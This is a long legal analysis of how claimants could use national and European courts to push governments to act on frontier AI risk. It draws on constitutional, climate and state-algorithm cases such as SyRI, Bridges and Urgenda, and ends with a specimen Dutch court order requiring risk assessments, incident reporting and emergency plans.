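In Germany, a constitutional complaint about inaction escapes the time limit only if parliament has done nothing at all to carry out a constitutional duty. If parliament has passed a rule that excludes the complainant, she must challenge that rule within a year. Otherwise anyone who missed the deadline could get around it by complaining that parliament had failed to pass a better law. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2018) explains this limit (paragraph 8) in a dispute about hunting. In 2013 parliament allowed landowners who reject hunting on ethical grounds to keep hunters off their land, but only if the owner was an individual. A foundation that owned land and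 opposed hunting complained that parliament had failed to give organisations the same right, and a chamber refused to take up the complaint.

Whether parliament has been inactive on frontier AI depends on how broadly the judges define the subject. If the subject is AI, the government can point to the AI Act and German laws on related matters. A claimant would do better with a narrower subject, such as the danger from tests before release or the loss of control over AI systems. A narrow definition worked in the triage case, where parliament had passed nothing specific to protect the complainants. The duty to act can also be a duty to improve an old law, so the break-ins of 2026 might help a claimant argue that earlier rules are no longer enough.

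A complainant must also go to other courts first if she can reasonably be expected to. This applies even when the statute gives those courts no discretion, because they can establish the facts and then refer the statute to the Constitutional Court. The chamber in the hunting case accepted an exception only where going to them would be obviously pointless. The Constitutional Court can in principle decide early, but a case's general importance is rarely enough while the facts remain unclear. Experts dispute how dangerous frontier AI is, so the judges would probably want another court to hear evidence first.

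Challenging the AI Act itself would not avoid this problem, because a constitutional complaint can in principle target only German public authority, according to *Grundrechte AP3*, a teaching paper from Universität Bonn.

The court accepts very few complaints. The 2012 figures in HWR Berlin's *Statistik BVerfG* imply that it accepted 154 of the 5,327 it decided, or just under 3 percent, and that 148 of those succeeded. The rate has probably not changed much since. The *Jahresbilanz 2025* of the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof, Bavaria's constitutional court, gives that court's long-term success rate as about 2.31 percent and describes the federal rate as roughly similar.

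These averages are a poor guide to how a carefully prepared complaint against a statute would fare. Almost 90 percent of the complaints the German court settled in 2025 attacked other courts' decisions, according to the Corte costituzionale's *Pubblicata la relazione annuale 2025 del Tribunale costituzionale federale* (2026), an Italian summary of the German court's annual report. Many come from people who simply lost a case.

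### Claims for fault in France and Belgium

In France a claimant normally starts by writing to the government to demand specific measures. If the government refuses or doesn't answer for two months, the claimant can ask an administrative court to annul the refusal. In *Grande-Synthe*, a town on the North Sea coast used this procedure to challenge France's climate policy. In 2020 the Conseil d'État ruled that the town could sue because its location exposed it to flooding, but that its mayor, who had also sued as a private person, could not.

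A claimant can also sue for damages, arguing that the state was at fault for doing nothing. This action suits dangerous technology fairly well. In 2004 the Conseil d'État held the French state liable for failing to protect workers from asbestos, because authorities responsible for safety at work must keep themselves informed of the risks and respond to them. Associations can bring the same action. In the climate case *L'Affaire du Siècle*, a Paris court awarded four organisations a symbolic euro each in 2021, but the court also relied on a French rule about ecological damage that would not cover most AI disasters.

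French administrative judges will not review a government's refusal to put a bill before parliament. In 2023 the Conseil d'État also refused to order a general reform of police identity checks, although it accepted that officers sometimes stopped people because of their race. The judges said they could not determine public policy in the government's place. They would probably reject a request to regulate frontier AI for the same reason, but they might consider a request for a particular decree or inspection.

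Belgian claimants can sue in the ordinary civil courts, under the general rule that anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it. The rule applies to parliament too. In 2006 Belgium's highest civil court accepted that the state could be liable because parliament had not given the courts enough resources to decide cases in a reasonable time. In *Klimaatzaak* ("climate case"), an association and more than 58,000 citizens argued that the federal state and the three regions had been careless about the climate. The Brussels Court of Appeal largely agreed in 2023, and also found breaches of the right to life and the right to private and family life.

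Someone suing over AI risk could use this procedure without a statute to challenge or a decision to annul. They would still need to show what a careful government would have done. In the climate cases, the Belgian and Dutch judges could rely on climate science and international targets for this. The case might also take a long time. The claimants in *Klimaatzaak* sued in 2015, and the parties spent about three years arguing over whether to hold the case in French or Dutch.

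### Why a group can lose on rights and win on a statute

In 2017 the Irish government adopted a plan for reaching a low-carbon economy by 2050, under a 2015 climate act. The plan allowed emissions to rise at first. Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group that is legally a company, argued that the plan breached the act and people's rights to life and bodily integrity. In *Friends of the Irish Environment CLG v. The Government of Ireland*, a judgment by Chief Justice Clarke (2020), Ireland's Supreme Court held that the group lacked standing to bring the rights claims but quashed the plan.

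A company has no life or body of its own, and Irish law normally allows people to rely only on their own rights. Clarke discussed two exceptions. In one, an organisation sued on behalf of unborn children. In the other, a charity sued with two former prisoners over the treatment of prisoners with psychiatric problems. The people affected in those cases could not easily assert their own rights, but almost anyone in Ireland could have sued over the climate. The group's only real explanation for suing alone was that it wanted to spare individuals the cost of losing.

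A group worried about AI might argue in an Irish court that the victims of a future catastrophe cannot sue. The judge would probably answer that people alive now face the danger and can sue today. Dutch law makes it easier for organisations to sue, as *Urgenda* showed.

Nobody disputed that the Irish group could argue that the plan breached the climate act. The act required a plan specific enough for a reasonable and interested person to judge whether it was realistic, and the government's plan relied on future technology without explaining how much it would contribute. The government objected that courts should not interfere in policy, but the court answered in paragraph 9.1 that "what might once have been policy has become law". An organisation suing over AI risk in Ireland should therefore look for a statute that ministers have breached, and should include at least one individual as a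 claimant if it also wants to rely on rights.

In Britain, campaign groups can often bring a judicial review, but only victims can rely on the Human Rights Act. Section 6(6) prevents even victims from using the Act to challenge a failure to legislate. Environmental groups have had more success with the Climate Change Act 2008. In 2022 the High Court found that the government had approved its net zero strategy without enough information about how far each policy would cut emissions, and in 2024 it found the revised plan unlawful too. Parliament has passed no comparable act on frontier AI.

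### Going on to the European Court of Human Rights

Before applying to the European Court of Human Rights, a claimant must raise the Convention argument in the national courts, which in Germany include the Constitutional Court. In April 2024 the European court rejected a climate change complaint by six young Portuguese people against Portugal because they had not first used the Portuguese courts. It also rejected their complaint against 32 other states because those states had no jurisdiction over them.

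An applicant to the European Court of Human Rights must be a victim of the alleged violation. On the day it decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court rejected a complaint by the former mayor of Grande-Synthe, who had moved to Brussels and no longer had a sufficient link to the town. In 2020, lawyers for Friends of the Irish Environment accepted in the Irish courts that the group could not take its case to Strasbourg. *KlimaSeniorinnen* has since opened that route to climate associations, but the judges justified this by the special features of climate change, such as the burden on future generations, so an AI association could not count on the same treatment.

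An organisation can improve its chances by suing together with individuals from the start. Rijnhout and colleagues mention access to the European court as a reason to do this, but add that Dutch courts have differed on whether to allow joint suits. In the Bonaire case, the judges let Greenpeace continue but held the residents' own claims inadmissible.

### Choosing something smaller than "regulate AI"

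A narrower claim gives judges a decision to review and a rule to test it against. It also avoids most objections that courts are making policy, though it usually does less to reduce the danger.

An organisation could challenge a government subsidy for AI development. If the Dutch government gave a company €50 million to train a large model without attaching safety conditions, the state would be helping to create the risk, which is easier to challenge than a failure to control others. An organisation can bring such a case in the Dutch administrative courts if the aims in its articles of association and its actual work cover the interest at stake, normally within six weeks of the decision. But even if the challenge succeeded, the company might train the model with private money.

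Neighbours and environmental groups can often challenge a permit for a data centre, but they would have to argue about noise, water or electricity rather than AI risk. Dutch and German judges generally won't cancel a permit because of a rule that protects the interests of someone other than the challenger, and planning rules don't protect anyone against dangerous models.

A claim could challenge a government's contract for an AI model, but usually only companies that wanted the contract can challenge how the state awarded it. British courts have sometimes been more generous. In 2021 the High Court let the Good Law Project, a campaign group, challenge the health secretary's failure to publish pandemic contracts on time, and the group won. A year later the court denied it standing in a case about public appointments. A similar claim about an AI contract could reveal whether anyone had tested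 the model.

**A missed statutory duty.** Friends of the Irish Environment won on this kind of claim, and so did Greenpeace in January 2025, when The Hague District Court held that the Dutch state was breaking the law by failing to do enough to meet its nitrogen targets. The AI Act also imposes duties on governments, such as giving the national authorities that enforce it adequate money and staff. A court could review whether a government has done so without deciding how dangerous AI is. But these authorities mostly supervise uses such as hiring software, because the Commission enforces the rules for frontier models.

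### A Dutch foundation and a German student

A foundation in Utrecht suing the state for a published risk assessment would do best to bring a collective action under the lighter test, without claiming damages. Before suing, it should add the protection of residents from dangerous AI to its articles of association, ask the state for talks and wait two weeks. It should also include a few residents as claimants in case it later wants to apply to the European Court of Human Rights.

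The state would probably object first that the foundation does not represent the Dutch population, citing the Supreme Court's new ruling. The foundation should therefore collect signatures and get public support from hospitals' or scientists' organisations before it sues. It could then argue that it is suited to speak for the general interest and has considerable support.

A student in Leipzig can't use the Dutch method, because Germany has no general collective action for such claims. If she complained directly to the Constitutional Court that parliament has not regulated frontier AI, the government would object that parliament and the EU have acted and that she should have challenged the existing German laws within a year.

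A claimant would do better to ask the German federal government in writing for one specific step, such as an expert analysis of the danger that people lose control of AI systems. If the government refuses, she can sue in an administrative court and, if she loses there, file a constitutional complaint. The Yemeni men in the Ramstein case took this route and got a ruling on the substance, though the process lasted from 2014 to 2025.

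The government would first object that no law gives the student a personal right to an expert analysis. She would have to derive that right from the duty to protect life and rely on the CERN decision, in which the judges expected the state to have experts analyse such dangers. Even if the administrative courts rejected this argument, they would have had to ask what the government knows about frontier AI, and she could use the answer in her constitutional complaint.

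## What do rulings against governments' own algorithms contribute?

Claimants have beaten several European governments in court over algorithms the state itself ran, for example to look for benefit fraud or to recognise faces in a crowd. They won mostly by relying on the right to private life. Such suits are still a small part of AI litigation. *Beyond Regulation* (Valadares Assunção, 2025) counts 49 of them among 500 AI cases from 39 jurisdictions. The table covers six rulings that a claimant worried about frontier AI could cite.

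| Country and year | System | Right | Flaw the judges found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 | Administrative decisions taken by algorithm alone | Constitutional rights of the people concerned | None, given the law's safeguards | The law stands, but officials may not rely solely on algorithms that rewrite their own rules unchecked |
| Netherlands, 2020 | SyRI, which linked official records to find possible fraud | Private life | Secret risk model, no independent check beforehand | The rules on SyRI lost their binding effect |
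| United Kingdom, 2020 | Live facial recognition by South Wales Police | Private life, data protection, equality | Too much discretion for officers, no proper check for bias | Declaration that the police had acted unlawfully |
| Slovakia, 2021 | Tax authority's risk scores for businesses | Privacy and data protection | No statute on the scoring and no safeguards | Ban on using sellers' tax numbers for the scoring |
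| Germany, 2023 | Police analysis of linked databases in Hesse and Hamburg | Control over one's personal data | Police could search before any identifiable danger existed | Hamburg's rule void, Hesse's in need of replacement |
| Spain, 2025 | BOSCO, which decides who gets help with electricity bills | Access to public information | Government kept the source code secret | Order to release the code |

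### When the state keeps its model secret

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) let Dutch authorities combine up to seventeen categories of data, including tax, work and housing records. A secret model gave points for suspicious patterns. If someone's score passed a threshold, officials could file a risk report on them and keep it for up to two years without telling them. The state used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

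Several civil rights organisations brought a collective action against the Dutch state over SyRI, its system for detecting fraud. The state told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but it refused to disclose the model because people might adapt their behaviour. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court found that it could not check this description (paragraph 6.49). It also could not tell whether the state had dealt with the risk that the model would link poverty or an immigrant background to fraud. Without insight into the model, or other safeguards to compensate, the court could not conclude that the intrusion into private life was proportionate, and it ruled against the state. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

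The SyRI judges still refused to order the state to hand over the model, because the claimants could ask for it in a separate administrative procedure. In Spain, Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, did get such an order after spending seven years trying to obtain the code of BOSCO. The Supreme Court held in September 2025 that the state cannot automatically refuse by invoking national security or intellectual property (Civio, *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard*, 2025). Civio is now preparing similar requests about algorithms in social security and employment services (Vink, *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, 2026).

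In the British case, the system compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of several hundred people. The police may have scanned about 500,000 faces in some 50 deployments. Edward Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, had been near the cameras twice. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal found, among other things, that the police had breached their statutory duty to consider equality because they had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although there was no clear evidence that it was. The manufacturer had refused to reveal details for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not excuse the police from their duty.

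This part of *Bridges* is useful to someone who can't prove that a frontier model is dangerous, because the police lost for failing to investigate. But their duty to investigate came from an equality statute, and no statute requires British authorities to consider the risk of an AI catastrophe in the same way.

The reasoning on secrecy is also harder to apply to frontier AI because companies hold most of the relevant information. A judge can easily blame a state for hiding its own model, but not for hiding a developer's test results that it has never seen. The claimant would have to argue that the government should have demanded those results, much as Georgia should have had studies of the power plant's pollution in *Jugheli*.

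Even full disclosure of a large language model would achieve less than disclosure did in Spain. BOSCO applies rules that people wrote, so an expert can read the code and find a mistake. Publishing a large language model's weights would not explain why it gave a particular answer, and nobody could recall the model afterwards.

### Safeguards that parliament must write

The German case concerned the Palantir software that the state of Hesse bought in 2017. About 2,100 people had access to it, and the police used it in some 14,000 cases a year, about 12,000 of them to prevent crimes before any specific danger had arisen. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted such analysis in principle but held that parliament must either restrict the data and methods the police may use or allow the analysis only when there is an identifiable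 danger to something as important as life or liberty.

The judges were especially wary of self-learning systems. They warned that such software can move so far from what people programmed that the state can no longer oversee it. If it comes from a private company or a foreign state, outsiders might also manipulate it unnoticed. The police may therefore use such systems only with special procedural safeguards, which the court did not specify because the complainants had not argued that point in enough detail.

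In the Slovak case, every shop had to send its cash register receipts to the tax authority in real time. The authority combined them with other data to score businesses and decide which to inspect. No law mentioned the scoring. According to a University of Antwerp case note, the authority had introduced it by a managerial decision, and 33 members of parliament challenged the system.

The Slovak judges held that a "silent law" cannot authorise automated assessment of people, even if an official takes the final decision. Husovec translates the main passages in *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making*. Parliament must provide for transparency, protection of individuals and independent supervision, before and after a system goes into use. The judges thought individuals should not have to keep correcting systematic faults by complaining about their own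 cases. If the authority cannot fix a fault, someone must have the power to order it to stop using the system in that form. Many people want similar things from frontier AI regulation: independent tests before release, monitoring afterwards and a way to halt a dangerous model.

The judges struck down only part of the system. The Constitutional Court of the Slovak Republic's *Yearbook 2021* explains that they declared the collection of buyers' identification numbers unconstitutional but let the tax authority keep collecting sellers' numbers, as long as it did not use them for automated risk assessment.

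Courts disagree about how much a human decision-maker helps the state. Valadares Assunção reports that in 2023 a Canadian court upheld a visa refusal that officials had prepared with a software tool, because an officer had made the final decision. The Slovak judges were more realistic, since an official with hundreds of files may simply follow the score.

In May 2018 a group of senators challenged a French data protection law that let authorities take more decisions by algorithm alone. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld the law in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) but held that officials must be able to explain in detail and intelligibly how the algorithm reached its result. They therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. This restriction applies only where no human takes part in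 the decision. A language model whose parameters stay fixed after training might not count as revising its own rules, but officials would struggle to explain its results in the detail required.

These requirements for legislation bind only the state, which needs a law before it may interfere with people's rights. The Slovak tax authority had to stop its scoring because it lacked such a law, but an AI developer may continue its work without one.

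### A special responsibility for new technology

The passage in the SyRI judgment that looks most useful to an AI claimant comes from *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about storing the fingerprints and DNA of people who had not been convicted. The European Court of Human Rights said that "any State claiming a pioneer role in the development of new technologies" has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. The Hague judges applied this to the Netherlands, although the state had not claimed to be a pioneer with SyRI (paragraph 6.84). They reasoned that technology was developing quickly and that people could hardly gauge how such a system affected their private lives. The Slovak judges relied on the same passage.

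A British claimant could quote it against a government that says it wants the country to lead the world in AI. But the European court was discussing how to balance a technology's benefits against the privacy that the state takes away by using it. Neither judgment requires a state to control what companies develop. *SyRI* is also a first-instance ruling, and no higher Dutch court has reviewed its reasoning.

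The balance may not favour the claimant either. Bridges lost his argument that facial recognition was a disproportionate interference with his private life, because its potential benefits were great and its effect on him was minor. A court could reason the same way about one person's small share of a risk that millions run.

### What changes when a company builds the model

Suppose a woman in Frankfurt brings two cases against Germany. The first is about the police using an AI model to analyse her phone records, and Germany has to justify the interference. The second is about a company in California training a model that might one day help criminals attack her hospital. Here the court applies the duty to protect, where the test is lenient towards the state, and even a sympathetic judge would have to decide what to order. Even in *Bridges*, where the police's rules had clear gaps, the Court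 of Appeal said it was not its job to design the new policies.

The people affected are also easier to identify when a government uses the algorithm itself. Bridges had walked past the cameras, and SyRI's critics could name the districts where the state had used it.

Courts are willing to judge a system by what a law would permit in future, so the difference in timing is smaller than it may seem. Hamburg had never used its power to analyse data, yet the complainants won, because people might never learn that the police had analysed their records and so could not be expected to wait. In *SyRI*, the judges accepted that the system did not currently use self-learning methods, but they took into account that the law allowed them. In both cases, though, an official could have done the harm simply by using the challenged power. The catastrophe that the woman in Frankfurt fears also requires a capable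 model, a criminal who misuses it and a hospital that fails to defend itself.

### From the state's own use to private use

The European Court of Human Rights has extended protection from state conduct to private conduct before, in cases about surveillance at work. In *Copland v. the United Kingdom* (2007), a state-run college had monitored an employee's phone calls, emails and internet use, and the UK lost because no law governed the monitoring. The case helped establish that the right to privacy covers messages sent at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private company had read an employee's messages, and Romania lost because its courts had not properly protected him from his employer. Someone suing over frontier AI could try the same sequence, starting with a model that the state itself uses.

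Such a case would avoid much of the difficulty with EU law, because the AI Act does not require any authority to use AI. The Slovak judges also noted that EU data protection law allows member states to give people stronger protection when public authorities process their data.

A case about police use of AI may produce the first such ruling. Hesse replaced its law after the 2023 judgment, and the new version lets the police use AI extensively. The GFF, which had won that judgment, filed another constitutional complaint in 2024, and in 2026 the court sent it to the other parties and to experts for comment. The GFF hopes the judges will decide which safeguards AI requires. If they required independent experts to test a model before the police use it, claimants would have a constitutional standard for AI models themselves. But the standard would probably concern privacy, errors and discrimination,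 so a model could meet it and still be able to help someone make a weapon.

A welfare case would probably be the easiest to win. A city that let a frontier model decide on benefits would face most of the objections to SyRI, and its officials could hardly explain the decisions. The Slovak judges held that an authority must secure access to the necessary information, even if an outside supplier built the system, and must consider this when buying it. With frontier AI, this rule would force a developer to open its model to inspection or lose the contract. But the victims would lose money or privacy rather than their lives, so the case would reveal little about catastrophic risk.

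Military AI comes closer to the danger that worries AI claimants. If a defence ministry let a model attack foreign networks on its own, the state would be creating the risk itself, and under the CERN decision it must stop contributing to a catastrophic danger. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for defence. But a lawsuit would be hard to win, because the government would keep the details secret and judges rarely overrule it on military matters. In 1987 Germany's Constitutional Court applied the lenient test for the duty to protect and rejected complaints from people who lived near American chemical weapons stores in West Germany.

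An ambulance service might make a better test case than any of these. Suppose a public service lets a frontier model decide which emergency calls are urgent, without independent tests or a plan for failures. The right to life would apply, the state would be responsible, the callers would be identifiable and the government would have little reason for secrecy. Existing case law also gives some support for extending the state's duty to cover private companies. In *Calvelli and Ciglio v. Italy* (2002), the European court held that states must have rules requiring hospitals, public or private, to protect their patients' lives. A claimant could argue that these rules must cover the AI models that hospitals use. To bring the developer in California within the state's duty, she would still have to persuade a court that the duty extends to companies that have no patients and may never have sold anything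 to a hospital.

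## What can courts order, and do governments comply?

A court that finds a government's inaction on frontier AI unlawful must decide what the government has to do. Judges can declare that the government has broken the law, set parliament a deadline, order the government to achieve a result, monitor progress, or make the state pay for delay. Lozada Gomez and Çalı (2025), in *From Litigation to Implementation*, note that scholars have written much less about what happens after climate rulings than about the rulings themselves. In the best-known climate cases, governments usually acted, but often late, and it is hard to tell how much they would have done anyway.

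### A declaration: Switzerland

The mildest remedy is a declaration, in which judges state that the government has broken the law and let it decide how to comply. The *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment was in effect a declaration. The European Court of Human Rights ordered Switzerland to pay €80,000 in costs but prescribed no climate measures. As EJIL: Talk!'s *Watch This Space Take 2* explains, the judges left Switzerland and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, to decide how to carry out the judgment.

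Switzerland paid what it owed under the judgment on time. In August 2024 its government, the Federal Council, said that Swiss climate policy already met the judgment's requirements, and rejected wider rights for associations to sue. *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, an entry in the case collection of International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, points out that the main laws the government relied on were older than the judgment. Parliament had passed one of them, a revised act on CO2 emissions, less than four weeks before the ruling.

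The Committee of Ministers was nevertheless fairly satisfied. Its September 2025 decision (Council of Europe, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, 2025) "strongly welcomed" the new legal framework and noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions. The Committee kept the case open and invited Switzerland to consider an independent body to monitor its climate policy. On 30 September 2026 Switzerland replied that it would not set one up. Boillet and Blattner (2026), in *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, see this refusal as part of a pattern of resistance since 2024. The claimants and Greenpeace want the Committee to take a harder line, according to Anliker (2026) in *Klima-Urteil*.

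If the judgment required a complete set of targets and a figure for future emissions, Switzerland has largely complied, but if it required a more ambitious policy, little has changed. The Committee can send a case back to the judges by a two-thirds majority if a state refuses to comply, but by 2025 it had done so only twice, over imprisoned government critics in Azerbaijan and Turkey. It is unlikely to send back the Swiss case, because Switzerland had only been invited to consider the step it declined.

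A government that lost an AI case could cite the EU's AI Act in the same way.

### A deadline for parliament: Germany and South Korea

The German parliament amended its climate act on 24 June 2021, eight weeks after the court published *Neubauer* and a year and a half before the court's deadline. A federal election was three months away. According to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*, the new law raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 percent below 1990 levels, added an 88 percent target for 2040, and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

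Meeting the targets proved harder. Under the act, a ministry whose sector exceeded its yearly limit had to propose an immediate programme of extra cuts. According to a Columbia Law School blog post, the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg ordered the federal government in November 2023 to adopt such a programme for transport and buildings. In May 2024 the same court found that the government's general climate programme also fell short of the law.

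Parliament then loosened the act, keeping its main targets but removing the rule that the environmental groups had just enforced. Since July 2024 the government has had to look mainly at Germany's total emissions up to 2030, and must take extra measures only if forecasts show an overshoot two years in a row. Greenpeace, Germanwatch and about 55,000 people have filed a new constitutional case against the amendment. A 2026 country report from Avosetta, a group of environmental lawyers, cites a Climate Action Tracker assessment that the current coalition's planned policies are insufficient to meet the statutory targets.

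The German constitutional ruling quickly led to a better law, but it did not stop a later parliament from weakening the mechanisms for implementing that law. If a lawsuit over AI led to a statutory duty to carry out risk assessments, a later parliament could remove that duty too.

South Korea's Constitutional Court decided a similar case in August 2024. The country's climate law aimed for carbon neutrality by 2050 and set an emissions target for 2030, but it set none for 2031 to 2049. The judges held that this gap pushed too much of the burden into the future and violated the constitutional right to a healthy environment. They left the 2030 target in place and gave parliament until 28 February 2026 to fill the gap.

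International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)* shows that the Korean judges took a different legal route from the German ones. They relied partly on the rule against insufficient protection, the counterpart of the rule under which the German complainants lost. This is encouraging for AI claimants because a court can find a breach of the duty to protect without any theory about future freedom. But the Korean judges could point to a specific nineteen-year gap in a statute with a fixed end date, and no AI law has such a gap.

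Parliament missed the deadline. International IDEA attributes the delay to political instability and elections, among other things. The climate minister told the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo and other media that the parties and ministries had not agreed in time. Parliament passed the amendment in late August 2026, and it was officially published on 8 September, more than six months late.

| Year | Cut from 2018 levels, lower end | Upper end |
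|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 53 percent | 61 percent |
| 2040 | 69 percent | 80 percent |
| 2045 | 84 percent | 90 percent |

At the lower end, emissions fall by about 16 percentage points every five years until they reach zero in 2050. The upper end requires larger cuts early and smaller ones later. 세계일보's *‘2040년 NDC 69~80%’ 탄소중립기본법, 국회 본회의 통과* reports that the president will choose the exact 2040 target by June 2031, and that emissions trading and other regulations will follow the lower end.

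Parliament had asked about 300 randomly selected citizens for advice. The campaign group Plan 1.5 says in 경향신문's *기후특위, 2040년 69~80%·2045년 84~90% 온실가스 감축 목표 합의* that 77.9 percent of them wanted larger cuts early on. The group says the law contradicts both the ruling and the citizens' advice. International IDEA considers the order implemented, which is true in the narrow sense that the law now contains targets for the missing years. But the range of targets lets a government choose a path almost as slow as the one the complainants feared.

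The Korea Times (2024) warned in an editorial that Korea's existing climate law would become ineffective if parliament missed the deadline. Ministers hurry to replace a lapsed tax because the government loses money, but the lapse of a climate law mainly hurts the people who sued for a stronger one. The lapse of a weak AI law would also mainly hurt the claimants, so they should ask the judges to keep it in force until a better one replaces it.

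### An order to reach a result: the Netherlands and Belgium

The Dutch state narrowly met the target in *Urgenda*. Lozada Gomez and Çalı put its 2020 emissions cut at about 25.5 percent, against the 25 percent that the courts had ordered. The margin was about 1 megatonne. Pandemic lockdowns very probably cut emissions by more than that, so the state would probably have missed the target without them.

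The order still changed policy. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists measures that ministers explicitly linked to the case:

- The government made a coal plant in Amsterdam close at the end of 2019 instead of 2024.
- In March 2020 it doubled that year's budget for green energy subsidies, from €2 billion to €4 billion.
- Parliament ended a tax exemption for imported waste.

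Emissions rose again in 2021, leaving them roughly 24 percent below the 1990 level. Parliament limited how much the remaining coal plants could emit from 2022 to 2024, but the government lifted the limit in June 2022 to save gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. High gas prices reduced demand enough to bring 2022 emissions to roughly 30 percent below the 1990 level.

The Urgenda order let the government choose how to cut emissions, so the government could use measures that worked quickly and drop them later. Lozada Gomez and Çalı warn that a short deadline may encourage such shortcuts at the expense of long-term goals. The order also set an emissions level only for the end of 2020, so Urgenda had little to enforce when emissions rose in 2021.

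The Brussels Court of Appeal followed the Dutch approach in *Klimaatzaak*. In 2021 a lower court had found the Belgian authorities at fault but refused to set a target, because it thought that would intrude on politics. In November 2023 the appeal judges ordered the federal state, Flanders and the Brussels region to help cut Belgian emissions by at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. They excluded Wallonia, whose policy they found adequate. They postponed a decision on penalty payments until official figures for 2022 to 2024 were available. Flanders announced that it would appeal.

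Nobody can tell until after 2030 whether Belgium has met the target. The judges also did not divide the cut among the three governments, so each can blame the others for a shortfall. An AI order covering several ministries would have the same weakness unless it specified what each minister had to do.

### Supervision and penalty payments: France

French judges sometimes check a government's progress before its target falls due. In *Grande-Synthe*, the Conseil d'État ordered the government in 2021 to take all necessary measures by March 2022 to reach the 40 percent emissions cut that French law required by 2030. In 2023 it found the government's measures insufficient and set a new deadline of June 2024, without imposing a penalty. Indian judges have supervised some policies far more closely and for much longer.

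Supervision has an advantage for AI because judges can adapt their demands as the technology changes. But it takes a lot of their time, and they need someone who can assess the government's reports for them.

The Conseil d'État went further on air pollution. In 2017 it ordered the government to bring nitrogen dioxide and fine dust below the EU limits as quickly as possible. Three years later eight areas still exceeded them, so the judges threatened a penalty of €10 million for every six months of further delay, the highest they had ever set against the state. They ordered the first payment in August 2021. By the end of 2023 the payments had reached €40 million. Only Paris and Lyon still exceeded the nitrogen dioxide limit, and the judges had halved the penalty rate because the air was improving.

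It is hard to say how much of this improvement the penalty caused, since old diesel cars were disappearing anyway. €40 million is a small amount for the French state, and most of the first payment stayed in the public sector because it went to public bodies that work on air quality. Friends of the Earth, which had brought the case, received €100,000 of the first €10 million.

Fines can do little to make a determined government comply. Bavarian courts fined the state for refusing to plan diesel bans in Munich, but the state paid the fines into its own treasury. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice held that judges could jail the responsible officials only if national law clearly allowed it.

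France's air pollution penalty was at least tied to a measurable limit. EU law limited nitrogen dioxide to a yearly average of 40 micrograms per cubic metre, and measuring stations recorded the levels, so a judge did not have to decide whether the government had tried hard enough.

### What a judge could check for AI

Frontier AI has no equivalent of those measuring stations. If a court ordered the Dutch state to keep any model that could "substantially help" someone make a biological weapon off the market, judges would have to decide how much help is substantial. Experts would disagree about how to test for it, and the results would depend on who questioned the model and which other tools it could use. A new model might make the test useless within months. EU law would probably also be an obstacle.

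An order to conclude a treaty would be no better, because other countries would have to agree. A court could order the government to propose negotiations, but it could hardly tell a serious attempt from a token one.

Judges can much more easily check whether something exists, such as a risk assessment, a reporting duty, an emergency plan or a decision with reasons. The Bonaire judges did something similar when they ordered the state to write its own emission targets into law. Such orders make it easy for governments to offer what Lozada Gomez and Çalı call procedural compliance without substantive action. Courts can best guard against this by stating in the order what each document must cover.

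Lozada Gomez and Çalı recommend that remedies in climate cases combine precise demands with some flexibility, leave room for new science, fit what the authorities can do and make progress visible. This advice is useful for AI too.

### A specimen order

The order below is for the Dutch foundation that wants its government to assess the risks of frontier AI. The order leaves the regulation of developers to the EU and does not specify what parliament must put in a law.

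*The court orders the State of the Netherlands:*

1. *to publish, within twelve months of this judgment and then every year for five years, an assessment of the risks that frontier AI poses to life in the Netherlands, covering at least cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, together with a review by experts who do not work for the government or for an AI developer;*
2. *to ensure, within eighteen months, that ministries, hospitals and operators of electricity and water networks report serious incidents involving AI to one named authority, and to publish the number and type of incidents every year;*
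3. *to adopt, within eighteen months, an emergency plan for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power supplies and for an engineered epidemic, naming who is in charge, and to test it in an exercise at least every two years;*
4. *to send parliament, within three months of each assessment, a decision with reasons on every protective measure that the assessment or the review recommends, including measures the State could support in the EU.*

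Under clause 1, the judge would check the date, the three subjects and the review. She would not have to decide whether the assessment was right, because the experts' criticism would be printed next to it. If the government ignored a well-known incident or test result, the experts would probably point that out. The government could choose friendly experts, so the foundation should ask for the right to propose some of them. South Korea's new climate law creates a science committee of 15 to 20 members to advise on policy, but Switzerland has rejected an independent council, so the government would probably resist this part most.

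A judge could check compliance with clause 2 by asking for the name of the authority, the rules that require the reports and the yearly figures. A figure of zero might mean that nothing had happened or that nobody had reported anything. She could compare the figures with incidents in the news. If the report left out an attack using AI that had shut down a hospital in Rotterdam for two days, the duty would not be working. EU law already requires many operators of essential services to report serious cyber incidents and lets countries ask for more, so this clause would mostly add a question about AI to an existing system.

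**Clause 3.** The plan would be partly secret, because knowing which hospitals lack backup power would help attackers. The state could publish a summary, along with the date and participants of each exercise, and the judge could read the rest if the foundation agreed. She could check whether the plan named someone in charge of every task, but only an exercise or a real emergency would show whether it worked.

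Under clause 4, the judge would list the recommended measures and check whether the government had answered each one. She would accept an answer such as "We will not require hospitals to keep paper records, because training staff would cost €30 million and backup computers protect patients better", even if she disagreed with it, but she would not accept "We take this very seriously".

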